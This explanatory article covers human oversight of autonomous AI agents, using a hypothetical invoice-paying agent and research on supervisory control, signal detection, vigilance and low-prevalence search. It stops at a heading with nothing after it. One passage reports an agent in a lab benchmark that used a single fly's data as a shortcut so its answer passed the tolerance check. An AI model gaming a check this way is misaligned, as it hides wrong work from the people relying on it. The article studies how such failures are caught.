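# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems in operation: what effective supervision requires and what research has found

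## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organization assigns particular people to watch the system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production spent decades studying how a person can supervise a machine that does most of the work by itself. AI agents have reopened the question. These systems receive a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as files, browsers, program code or payment systems. Because an agent can do damage before anyone has looked at its work, legislators and companies often ask for a human supervisor, but it is less clear what the supervisor should do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that proposals for human oversight typically don't specify what it involves, and that people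 in different disciplines use the same terms for quite different jobs.

### An agent that pays invoices

An imaginary manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an AI agent to pay them. The agent reads each invoice, looks for the matching purchase order and delivery note, compares the amounts, picks a date and sends the payment to the bank. Four people share the supervision.

The finance manager sets the agent's limits before it starts. It may pay only suppliers in the company's register, and it needs the financial controller's permission for any payment above €10,000. Every smaller payment waits in a queue for an hour, then goes to the bank unless the accounts clerk watching the queue stops it. After the end of the month, an internal auditor checks a sample of payments against the paperwork and can require changes to the agent's settings.

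Older software would have recommended which bills the same department should pay and which it should query, and no money would have left the account until an employee acted. The agent sends the money unless somebody stops it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's announcement of its guidance on agents, gives making a payment and updating a customer database as examples of changes that an agent can make to its environment. Findings about judges who read a risk score, or radiologists who read a flagged scan, concern software that only advises, so they need some care when applied to agents.

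### From goal to plan to action

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer". The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model interprets it and breaks it into a plan. The action layer carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services, and the agent may revise the plan as it meets errors or fills gaps. Something can go wrong at each step, and Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

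People have long delegated actions to machines, but a user who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. Suppose an invoice reaches the manufacturer's agent without an order number. An employee would call the purchasing department, but the agent might search for an earlier order from the same supplier with the same total and attach the invoice to it. The supplier would be paid the right amount and the books would balance, but nobody would have checked whether the goods arrived.

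Passi and Singh observed a case like this in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers gave agents benchmark tasks modelled on their ordinary work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the speeds of each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly with a heavily labelled track to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the output fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed, though a less typical fly would have produced a wrong answer. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, because checking the answer could not have revealed it.

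So the supervisor of an agent has to check the many steps it took as well as the result. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, producing a 7,230-word log. Nobody will read that much for each of 2,000 invoices, and a company that tried would lose most of what it gained by using an agent. Supervisors therefore always have to choose which parts of the logs to read.

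### What a supervisor does

The idea of a person directing a machine at intervals and otherwise watching it developed in engineering, where it is called supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early landmark, is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It treats the operator's role as dependent on how much the computer does, and reviews models of human supervisory control of "semiautonomous systems". A later retrospective from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing and intervening among the supervisor's functions. Operators of those early manipulators still composed the sequence of movements that the machine carried out, whereas an AI agent also composes the sequence, which relieves the supervisor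 of most of the programming and much of the planning.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Because oversight is deliberate, it excludes chance discoveries, such as a warehouse worker happening to notice that the company paid twice for the same pallets. Nobody gave him the task, and the company cannot count on him to notice next time. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the number of times a supervisor intervenes or approves does not measure its effectiveness.

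Gaube and colleagues describe forms of effective oversight that vary in difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the supervisor must notice bad behaviour that the system has not flagged. The hardest is what they call synergy, in which the supervisor corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. This requires more than catching errors, since a supervisor who rejected every output would catch them all but also block the correct ones.

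Oversight is a repeating cycle in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. The intervention changes what the system does, and the supervisor monitors it again. Suppose the clerk sees an €8,000 payment to a long-standing supplier at an unfamiliar bank account (monitoring). The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice, in which case the company may never get the money back (assessing the risk). She can hold the payment or let it go, and either is a decision (deciding). If she holds it, rings the supplier and asks the finance manager to bar the agent from accepting new account numbers, she has intervened both in the payment and in the way the agent works. Each step can fail on its own, and each depends on conditions, such as time, information and authority, that she may lack.

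Her call to the finance manager passes the problem to another part of the organization, and Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three such layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs and tries to stop or correct them before they do harm. The clerk and the controller work here.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system, the task or the organization. The finance manager works here when she studies how often the agent matches invoices to old orders and tightens its instructions.
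- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. The auditor works here. Gaube and colleagues describe this layer, too, as monitoring in real time, though their own example, a hospital officer who draws on patient reports to order the retraining of a model, suggests a slower clock.

Each layer of oversight reveals different failures. If the agent pays for one delivery twice, three weeks apart and under two invoice numbers, each payment will look normal in the queue, and only someone who compares payments across those weeks will notice the duplicate.

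One person may fill several of these roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes is both a user and a supervisor. Dividing the roles among more people has its own risks. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, documenting who did what revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework came out of a seminar of specialists, who applied it to four areas of work as an exercise in documentation. It organizes the problem well, but nobody has yet shown that organizations that adopt it have fewer failures.

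### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms dominate discussion of human oversight, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and writers often use them loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role in a decision process. A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces its output by default, but they can intervene to prevent, change or override the output, or to change the process itself.

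The quickest way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If the controller falls ill, payments above €10,000 stop, so she is in the loop. If the clerk falls ill, the smaller payments still go out after their hour in the queue, so the clerk is on the loop. The two jobs look alike because both people sit at a screen and can refuse a payment. A widely used scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels, though the scale presents the change as one more increment of machine authority.

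What it means to oversee an autonomous system depends on which of its decisions is being overseen. In one example, a driver is "in the loop" for a self-driving car's lane changes, because the car needs the driver's confirmation, and "on the loop" for its route, because the car chooses the route unless the driver objects. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than any driver could react, so the driver can influence the braking only if its settings can be adjusted beforehand. A company's statement that it "keeps a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the company specifies for which action.

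Baum and Laux also ask whether the supervisor's judgment is independent of the system. They call the arrangement complementary when the supervisor forms her view alongside the system, as a clerk does when she checks an agent's payments against her own knowledge of the suppliers. If after a year she finds suspicious only what she has learned from the agent to find suspicious, the arrangement has become hybrid. She has the same role and can still stop the agent, but she is a less useful check on it.

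### Is an approval oversight?

Baum and Laux assign oversight to the person *on* the loop, who corrects the process from outside it. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the AI and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A person who must approve every output, such as a payment, is part of the process, because it can't continue without her approval. If she approves each payment without judging it, she is *in* the loop but provides no oversight, since the same payments would have gone through without her.

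Passi and Singh, who criticize the habit, report that policymakers and industry leaders commonly describe oversight as having a human in the loop. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses the phrase for designs that integrate human oversight into automated decisions at strategic points. In its guidance, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, asks organizations to define checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit this "human oversight" regularly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records that the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counted human approval of outputs among the forms of involvement that serve the aims of oversight. She was speaking at the seminar behind Gaube and colleagues' framework, and added that the European Union's AI Act uses a narrower concept.

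The dispute is smaller than it looks, because no one in it defends approval without review. IMDA wants audits because people come to trust a capable agent too much, and the Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* repeats European guidance that a decision remains solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it. The disagreement is over the conscientious controller, who reads the file behind each large payment and refuses the bad ones. Baum and Laux would say that she is both a working part of the process and its overseer, and they warn that combining these roles invites conflicts of interest and uncritical acceptance of the machine's output. Their remedies are an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and displays that show her where her judgment departs from an independent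 benchmark. In her case, the ordinary usage, which calls her work oversight, seems good enough, since her refusal prevents a loss just as the clerk's veto does. The stricter vocabulary is more useful against a company that offers its approval records as proof of oversight, since those records prove only that somebody clicked.

### Before, during and after the action

Supervision can also happen at different times. Passi and Singh describe steering before the agent runs, monitoring while it runs, and auditing after it finishes. Baum and Laux similarly divide the work of the person on the loop into anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous modes. The manufacturer uses all three.

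| Person | Task | Timing | Position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets and revises the agent's limits | Before | On the loop | Systemic |
| Financial controller | Approves or refuses payments above €10,000 | During | In the loop | Real-time |
| Accounts clerk | Watches the queue and can stop smaller payments | During | On the loop | Real-time |
| Internal auditor | Traces a sample of the month's payments | After | On the loop | Compliance |

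Baum and Laux distinguish supervision "during" an action from supervision "after" it by whether the person can still act before the output takes effect, however many hours have passed. If the bank held all payments until the auditor had reviewed them, her monthly review would count as supervision during the action, despite the long delay. But the suppliers already have the money, so she can mainly change what the agent does next month. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a real case of this kind, in which eight university tutors reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with students and gave feedback on its answers, long after the students had read them. Faas and colleagues expect such work to become more common, because review after the fact can cover volumes that nobody could watch live.

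The finance manager can change limits set in advance after seeing how the agent behaves in her own company, which she cannot do with ordinary product design. These limits also work at any speed. Baum and Laux suggest that they may remain workable where agents act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for a person to react. Gaube and colleagues expect that real-time oversight may prove infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need guardrails before deployment. Both papers base this on the nature of the systems and do not test it. A limit also covers only what somebody thought of. The manufacturer's €10,000 threshold still applies while the clerk is asleep, but it will let through any number of wrong payments of €9,000.

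## What conditions must hold for oversight to work?

When a wrong payment of €9,000 falls below the manufacturer's limit, only the accounts clerk can stop it before it reaches the bank, and she needs more than diligence to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, she can carry out that action, she knows about both the risk and the remedy, and she wants to use the remedy.

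### The four conditions

- Causal power: the supervisor can "establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here means the system, its effects or the risk itself.
- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, such as what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would follow.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and, once she has decided, follow it through.
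- Fitting intentions: her intentions fit her role, so she means to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and other people.

Sterz and colleagues claim that a supervisor must meet all four conditions to be effective, and that meeting them is enough. They deliberately leave out competence because it makes a person more likely to know what to do and to manage to do it, which the four conditions already cover.

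### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the €8,000 payment to a long-standing supplier, bound for an unfamiliar bank account, comes from a forged invoice. The clerk sees the new account number, suspects fraud and presses the stop button. The accounting program marks the invoice as stopped, but it sent the day's payment file to the bank an hour ago, so the money leaves anyway. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option because it only seems to give her influence. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option. If she could stop the payment only by halting the whole queue, delaying payment to a hundred suppliers, she would still have causal power but might well hesitate to use it.

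Now suppose her button works, but her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the order number without the bank account. The payment looks like every other payment to that supplier, so she lets it go. She has lost epistemic access. She could regain it while still unsure whether the supplier had changed banks, as long as she knew that the account was new and that a phone call would settle the question. She would also need to know which number to call, because the one on a forged invoice may belong to the forger.

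The effect of exhaustion on self-control is harder to isolate, because a tired person also reads badly and cares less. Sterz and colleagues expect exhaustion to weaken epistemic access, self-control and intentions together. But the clerk, in the eleventh hour of a shift at the end of the quarter, could lose self-control alone. She reads the new account number, understands what it may mean and intends to ring the supplier, but loses her train of thought and doesn't call before the payment's hour in the queue runs out. Self-control in this sense depends little on strength of character, because some jobs make it impossible for anyone to maintain. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A person can, however, act fast and still have self-control. They count someone who hits a stop button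 by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as having made a real decision.

An overseer's intentions must fit the role, and incentives can prevent this even when she means no harm. A rested clerk with a good screen and a working button can still fail if the company pays her a bonus for every payment that clears the queue. Calling a supplier to check a change of bank details would take ten minutes, in which she could clear another dozen invoices, so she tells herself that suppliers change banks all the time. Unlike the racist admissions supervisor whom Sterz and colleagues imagine overriding a system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, she wishes no one harm, but the bonus gives her a goal that conflicts with oversight.

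Even conscientious people can have intentions that don't fit the role of overseer. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Most of them began by marking every answer themselves instead of overseeing the system, which left under 15 seconds for each answer, and later called the approach inefficient and the goal unachievable. One participant knew that she was supposed to oversee the system, but said that the layout of the answers had sent her back to her old habits. An accounts clerk who rebuilt every match by hand would likewise run out of time before examining most of the day's payments.

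### Are the four really necessary and sufficient?

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the ones that make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A clerk who lets the forged invoice through for a share of the money is fully responsible but ineffective, because she lacks fitting intentions. If a clerk's stop button does nothing, she is neither effective nor responsible, however good her intentions, and this matters when the company assigns blame.

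An experiment with a simulated delivery drone gives some reason to doubt the claim that causal power is necessary. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants watched ten short flights. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Six actions were displayed, and a support system let some participants select any of them but greyed out all but four, two or one for others. Over the first nine flights, people with only one selectable action made better decisions than everyone else. The researchers rigged the tenth flight so that every action led to a crash, and afterwards the people with one option felt less responsible than the rest. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly among those with two, four or six options.

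So results improved when the supervisor had almost nothing left to decide. But the researchers had built the support system never to remove the right action in those nine flights, so a participant with one option only had to press the remaining button. If that option had been wrong, she could have refused it, but refusing would not have saved the drone. The result is compatible with Sterz and colleagues, whose conditions concern what the supervisor contributes. It does mean that a company can have good outcomes with an ineffective supervisor as long as the machine is right, and that a count of crashes won't show whether the supervisor is effective. The answers about responsibility carry less weight, since they record how people felt in a simulation where no real drone could crash.

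A smaller difficulty is that a supervisor who lacks knowledge or self-control may still avert a particular harm by chance. An exhausted clerk will sometimes notice a forgery, and one who cannot see account numbers may hold the payment because the amount looks odd. These cases don't undermine the argument for the four conditions, which is about averting harm reliably.

### Two later lists

Gaube and colleagues built on the four conditions to produce five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. They describe monitoring as a search for cues that continues until the supervisor has enough evidence to justify stepping in. The relevant information must be available, and she must detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, which requires authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. The intervention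 must also be feasible in the circumstances.

Splitting epistemic access into three parts is useful because each needs a different fix. If the screen omits the account number, the company has to add it. If the number is there among thirty other fields, highlighting any changed account would help the clerk detect it. If she sees the highlight but takes it for a routine update, she needs training in how invoice fraud works. Feasibility also covers the effort and cost of intervening. Sterz and colleagues count halting the whole queue to stop one payment as a real option. Under the later list it might fail as infeasible, which seems a better description of a control that no sensible clerk would use for €8,000.

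Passi and Singh, who wrote specifically about agents, name four components: adequate knowledge, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. They divide epistemic access differently, into knowledge and observation. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, while observation means seeing and interpreting what it is doing in a particular case, including its intermediate steps. A clerk may know that the agent sometimes attaches old orders to new invoices, but she still has to see which invoices it did this to today. Control includes the limits people set beforehand, such as which tools the agent may use and which actions need confirmation.

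Intervention depends on the other three components. Passi and Singh write that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, and partly because the market rewards products that finish a task without interrupting anyone.

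The table matches each of the four original conditions to its nearest equivalents in the two later lists.

| Original condition | Closest of the five preconditions | Closest of the four components | Failure in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority and skill to act; a feasible intervention | Control; timely intervention | The payment file left before she pressed stop |
| Epistemic access | Information available, detected and interpreted | Knowledge; observation | The screen omits the bank account |
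| Self-control | No separate heading; lapses of attention impair detection | None | She forgets the call she meant to make |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness, as part of being able to act | None | Her bonus rewards speed |

All three accounts require that the supervisor know enough and be able to change something, but they agree much less about her state of mind. Someone who inspected the manufacturer using only the four components would find that the clerk on a bonus had not intervened, but not why. Passi and Singh partly address the reason when they urge organizations that deploy agents to provide time, training and staff for oversight. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both later accounts draw on the first. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who co-wrote the first account, also helped to write the framework with five preconditions, and Passi and Singh cite the first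 account. All three are arguments about what supervisors need, and none measures whether supervisors who have it prevent more harm.

### Three kinds of success

Each account describes what makes oversight effective, but that depends on the kind of success the company wants. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms, handover, error detection and synergy, and oversight can achieve one without the others. Suppose that 20 of the month's 2,000 invoices are forged or wrong and that paying one costs the company €8,000 on average. The agent also passes 30 unreadable scans to the clerk, who deals with all of them correctly. If she trusts everything else the agent does, the company pays the 20 bad invoices and loses €160,000, even though handover worked perfectly.

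A more suspicious clerk detects errors fairly well, stopping 16 of the 20 bad payments, but she also holds 100 good ones, each costing €20 in staff time and late fees. Synergy requires that she and the agent together do better than either would alone, so the comparison needs a third case, in which she processes every invoice by hand, lets ten bad ones through and holds no good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad invoices paid | Good payments held | Wrong decisions | Loss |
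|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | €160,000 |
| Clerk alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | €80,000 |
| Agent and suspicious clerk | 4 | 100 | 104 | €34,000 |

The pair does better than either the agent or the clerk when measured in money, leaving aside her wages, but it makes far more wrong decisions than either. The company therefore has to choose its measure before it can say whether it has achieved synergy. Money seems the obvious measure for payments, but a false alarm in a hospital or a benefits office may itself do serious harm, so the number of wrong decisions would matter much more there.

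Gaube and colleagues describe the three forms as increasingly demanding, but a company that has the hardest may still lack one of the easier two. The suspicious clerk, for example, would be unable to take over if the agent broke down and she had no login for the bank's website or had never made a payment by hand. Handover also requires a different kind of knowledge, because she has to understand the situation quickly enough to continue from where the agent stopped.

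### Does success depend on the person or the organization?

In every version of the forged invoice example, people other than the clerk largely caused the failure. A programmer scheduled the payment file, a designer left out the account number, and managers set the shifts and the bonus scheme. One could fairly ask why the conditions for successful oversight should describe the clerk at all.

Sterz and colleagues have a partial answer. They group factors that help or hinder oversight into technical design, the individual and the environment, and trace how each factor affects the four conditions. In their theory, the organization can therefore create or destroy the conditions, and sometimes one measure does both. A clerk who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report each time she stops a payment, she may stop fewer of them. They also allow several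 people to be responsible for the same risk, as long as each has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

The definition leaves out companies that divide these requirements among their staff. Suppose the clerk can see the changed account but cannot stop the payment, and the controller can stop it but cannot see the account. Neither is effective under the definition, yet they will catch the forgery if they talk to each other. Sterz and colleagues concede that their account of responsibility leaves out groups for simplicity, and say that it could be adapted. The later framework handles this case more easily because it counts coordination as part of what enables a supervisor to act. Passi and Singh go further and treat oversight as a responsibility that the builders and deployers of agents share, with the deployer specifying who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that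 it rerun a task.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing each of an AI agent's actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only broad patterns means finding some harms too late. They want the overseer to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, constraints, values and the circumstances in which the agent must stop and refer the matter to a human. Afterwards, the overseer inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. They say the overseer must also spell out the reasons for the rules in advance, because they doubt that an agent's understanding can be reliably checked and corrected in conversation, as a manager can do with an employee.

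At the manufacturer, this would move much of the burden to the finance manager, and the four conditions would then apply to her too. If she instructs the agent to refer every changed bank account to the clerk, she has causal power only if the instruction changes what the agent does, and epistemic access only if she reads enough of the logs to know whether it did. The proposal is a philosophical argument that nobody has tested in a workplace, but it shows that the conditions can apply to people other than the one at the screen. The objection is correct that the conditions are not a complete account of an oversight arrangement, but they remain a good test of whether a particular person can do the job the company has given her.

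### How much is enough?

The other objection is that the conditions name what a supervisor needs without specifying how much. The definitions use the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say that the vagueness is deliberate, because different jobs need different things. Someone beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems to the provider. They add that effectiveness is a matter of degree, and that calling a supervisor effective means she is effective enough for her context. They describe how much is enough as an open and important question and leave it aside. The later accounts don't answer it either. Passi and Singh ask for "adequate" knowledge and "meaningful" control, and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as aiming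 to mitigate risks "sufficiently".

The reply is reasonable up to a point, since no single figure could suit both robots and university admissions. But if sufficient knowledge means whatever the supervisor needs to know to avert the risk, then any supervisor who fails through ignorance must have known too little, and no failure could count against the theory. The conditions work well for diagnosing what went wrong with the forged invoice, but they are much less useful to a company that wants to know in advance whether an hour in the queue is long enough.

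To get an amount, the company must first decide how much harm it will accept. If the manufacturer can tolerate two bad payments a month out of 20, the clerk needs to catch 90 per cent of them, and the suspicious clerk catches only 80 per cent. The company can then lengthen the hour, highlight changed accounts or give her fewer payments to watch, and measure whether she reaches the target. The answer applies only to the current agent. If an update cut the bad payments from 20 a month to four, a clerk who caught half of them would meet the same target.

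## Why do competent supervisors miss failures?

The suspicious clerk, who stopped 16 of 20 bad payments, had a working stop button and a good screen, and she wanted to catch the other four, but she missed them because her evidence was ambiguous. A forged invoice can look ordinary, and an honest supplier can change banks, so anyone who acts on such clues will sometimes be wrong. Supervising a machine also makes these errors more frequent. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the Second World War, mostly in laboratories and simulators.

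### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse judgements made from imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI, because they consider detecting errors reliably crucial to effective oversight. In the theory, a supervisor's results depend on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell failures from acceptable actions, and her criterion, meaning how much evidence she requires before she intervenes.

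Suppose the clerk mentally gives every payment a suspicion score. A new bank account, an odd amount or a misspelt address raises the score. Failures score higher on average than good payments, but the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which she stops a payment. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, describes the criterion as a minimum level of internal certainty.

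Nobody can observe the scores, but her record is enough to estimate her sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of failures she stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good payments she stops. The function z turns each share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.842 and z(5%) is about −1.645. The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width.

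### Fewer needless stops, more missed failures

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has improved, and only 50 of its next 10,000 payments, about five months' worth, are failures. The clerk still catches 80 per cent of the failures and stops 5 per cent of the good payments, so her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. Suppliers complain about the delays, and she starts to demand stronger evidence before stopping a payment. She reads invoices as well as before, so her d′ stays the same, but her criterion becomes stricter.

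| | Original criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.65% |
| Failures caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Good payments stopped, out of 9,950 | about 498 | about 64 |
| Stops that were justified | 7% | 28% |
| All payments decided correctly | 94.9% | 99.1% |

The clerk now misses 25 failures instead of 10, yet most of the figures that a manager is likely to see have improved. Needless stops have fallen by 87 per cent, a larger share of her stops are justified, and her overall accuracy has risen. Suppliers report a delayed payment within days, whereas a forged invoice may go unnoticed until the auditor finds it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with bias. The warning applies especially when failures are rare, because a clerk who approved every payment for all five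 months would still be 99.5 per cent accurate.

If a bad payment costs €8,000 and a needless stop costs €20, as before, the original criterion costs the company about €90,000 and the stricter one about €201,000. Even the original criterion is too strict at those prices. With the same sensitivity, the cheapest policy would catch about 47 failures and hold about 1,670 good payments, for a total loss of about €59,000. But at ten minutes per call, it would also require nearly 290 hours of phone calls, which the clerk may not have time for.

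Telling the clerk to be more careful will mostly shift her criterion, so she will catch more failures but also stop more good payments. To catch more failures without stopping more good payments, the company has to raise her sensitivity, perhaps by showing her the supplier's old bank account beside the new one. Langer and colleagues point out that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or the criterion.

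They also extend the theory to unfair outputs, which is harder because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If the agent habitually pays small suppliers last, the company cannot score the clerk's objection as a catch or a false alarm until it decides whether that practice is acceptable. Their paper is a theoretical proposal and does not measure how large any of these effects are among people who supervise AI. The best evidence on that comes from older research on watching and searching.

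### Hours of watching

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He then developed a laboratory test in which people watched the hand of a clock-like dial move in regular steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

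*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the decline in detection over time. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

When people catch fewer signals over time, they may have lost sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, or adopted a stricter criterion, requiring more evidence before they respond. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes vigilance research for relying on detection rates alone, which can't distinguish the two. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman from the late 1970s that did distinguish them. Participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to notice a tone embedded in a burst of noise. Others heard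 only tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than the others they remembered. Catches and false alarms both declined in all four groups, which points to a stricter criterion. Sensitivity declined only in the group that compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

Researchers still disagree about how common the loss of sensitivity is. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found it in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate report more recent challenges to that conclusion. One is that people on a long watch may stop looking for a while. During that time they produce neither catches nor false alarms, which is statistically difficult to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

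The accounts clerk sees about a dozen payments an hour, which is very slow compared with the rates in these experiments. The research suggests that at slow rates, most of the decline comes from a stricter criterion for flagging a problem. She would probably let more doubtful payments through as the day went on, though she could still recognize a bad one. Breaks and feedback would be more promising remedies than reminders to stay alert. Her decline should also be smaller than Mackworth's, because each payment stays in the queue for an hour, while a double step lasts only a moment. These are inferences from experiments that used dials and tones, not AI.

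### Looking for something rare

A payment in a queue is more like an X-ray, which stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with vigilance experiments and explains why rare targets worry people who study screening. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. In the payments example, the base rate (the share of all actions that are failures) is five in 1,000.

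In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects detection, using an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times the share of targets when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so expertise does not remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These rates don't isolate the effect of rarity, because real tumours and concealed weapons are also hard to see.

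One explanation is that people adjust their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before acting, to how often they expect failures. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* treats the proportion of bags with targets as affecting response bias but not detection performance. The adjustment is partly reasonable. If half of all payments were bad, 94 per cent of the clerk's stops under her original criterion would be justified. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, only 7 per cent are, though she reads the invoices just as well. A clerk whose stops are wrong 13 times out of 14 will be tempted to require more evidence, even when the company would be better off if she did not.

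Boredom may matter as much as expectation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed online searches by 60 people for a coloured letter T among Ls, with about 1,420 searches per person. The T appeared in 10 per cent of searches for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did.

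The result was stronger than Dewis and colleagues had expected, and they conclude more cautiously that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Participants reported their own mind wandering, and being asked about it frequently may have kept them more attentive. The study used letters on a home computer and no AI system, so it supports a mechanism but does not show how often supervisors miss failures.

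The problem has proved hard to fix. In one series of experiments, Wolfe's team tried seven changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

Improving the agent may therefore lower the clerk's catch rate. If an update cuts the bad payments from 20 a month to four, and her miss rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the manufacturer will pay fewer than two bad invoices a month instead of four. It still gains, but less than it would if she kept catching 80 per cent.

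### Trusting a system that is usually right

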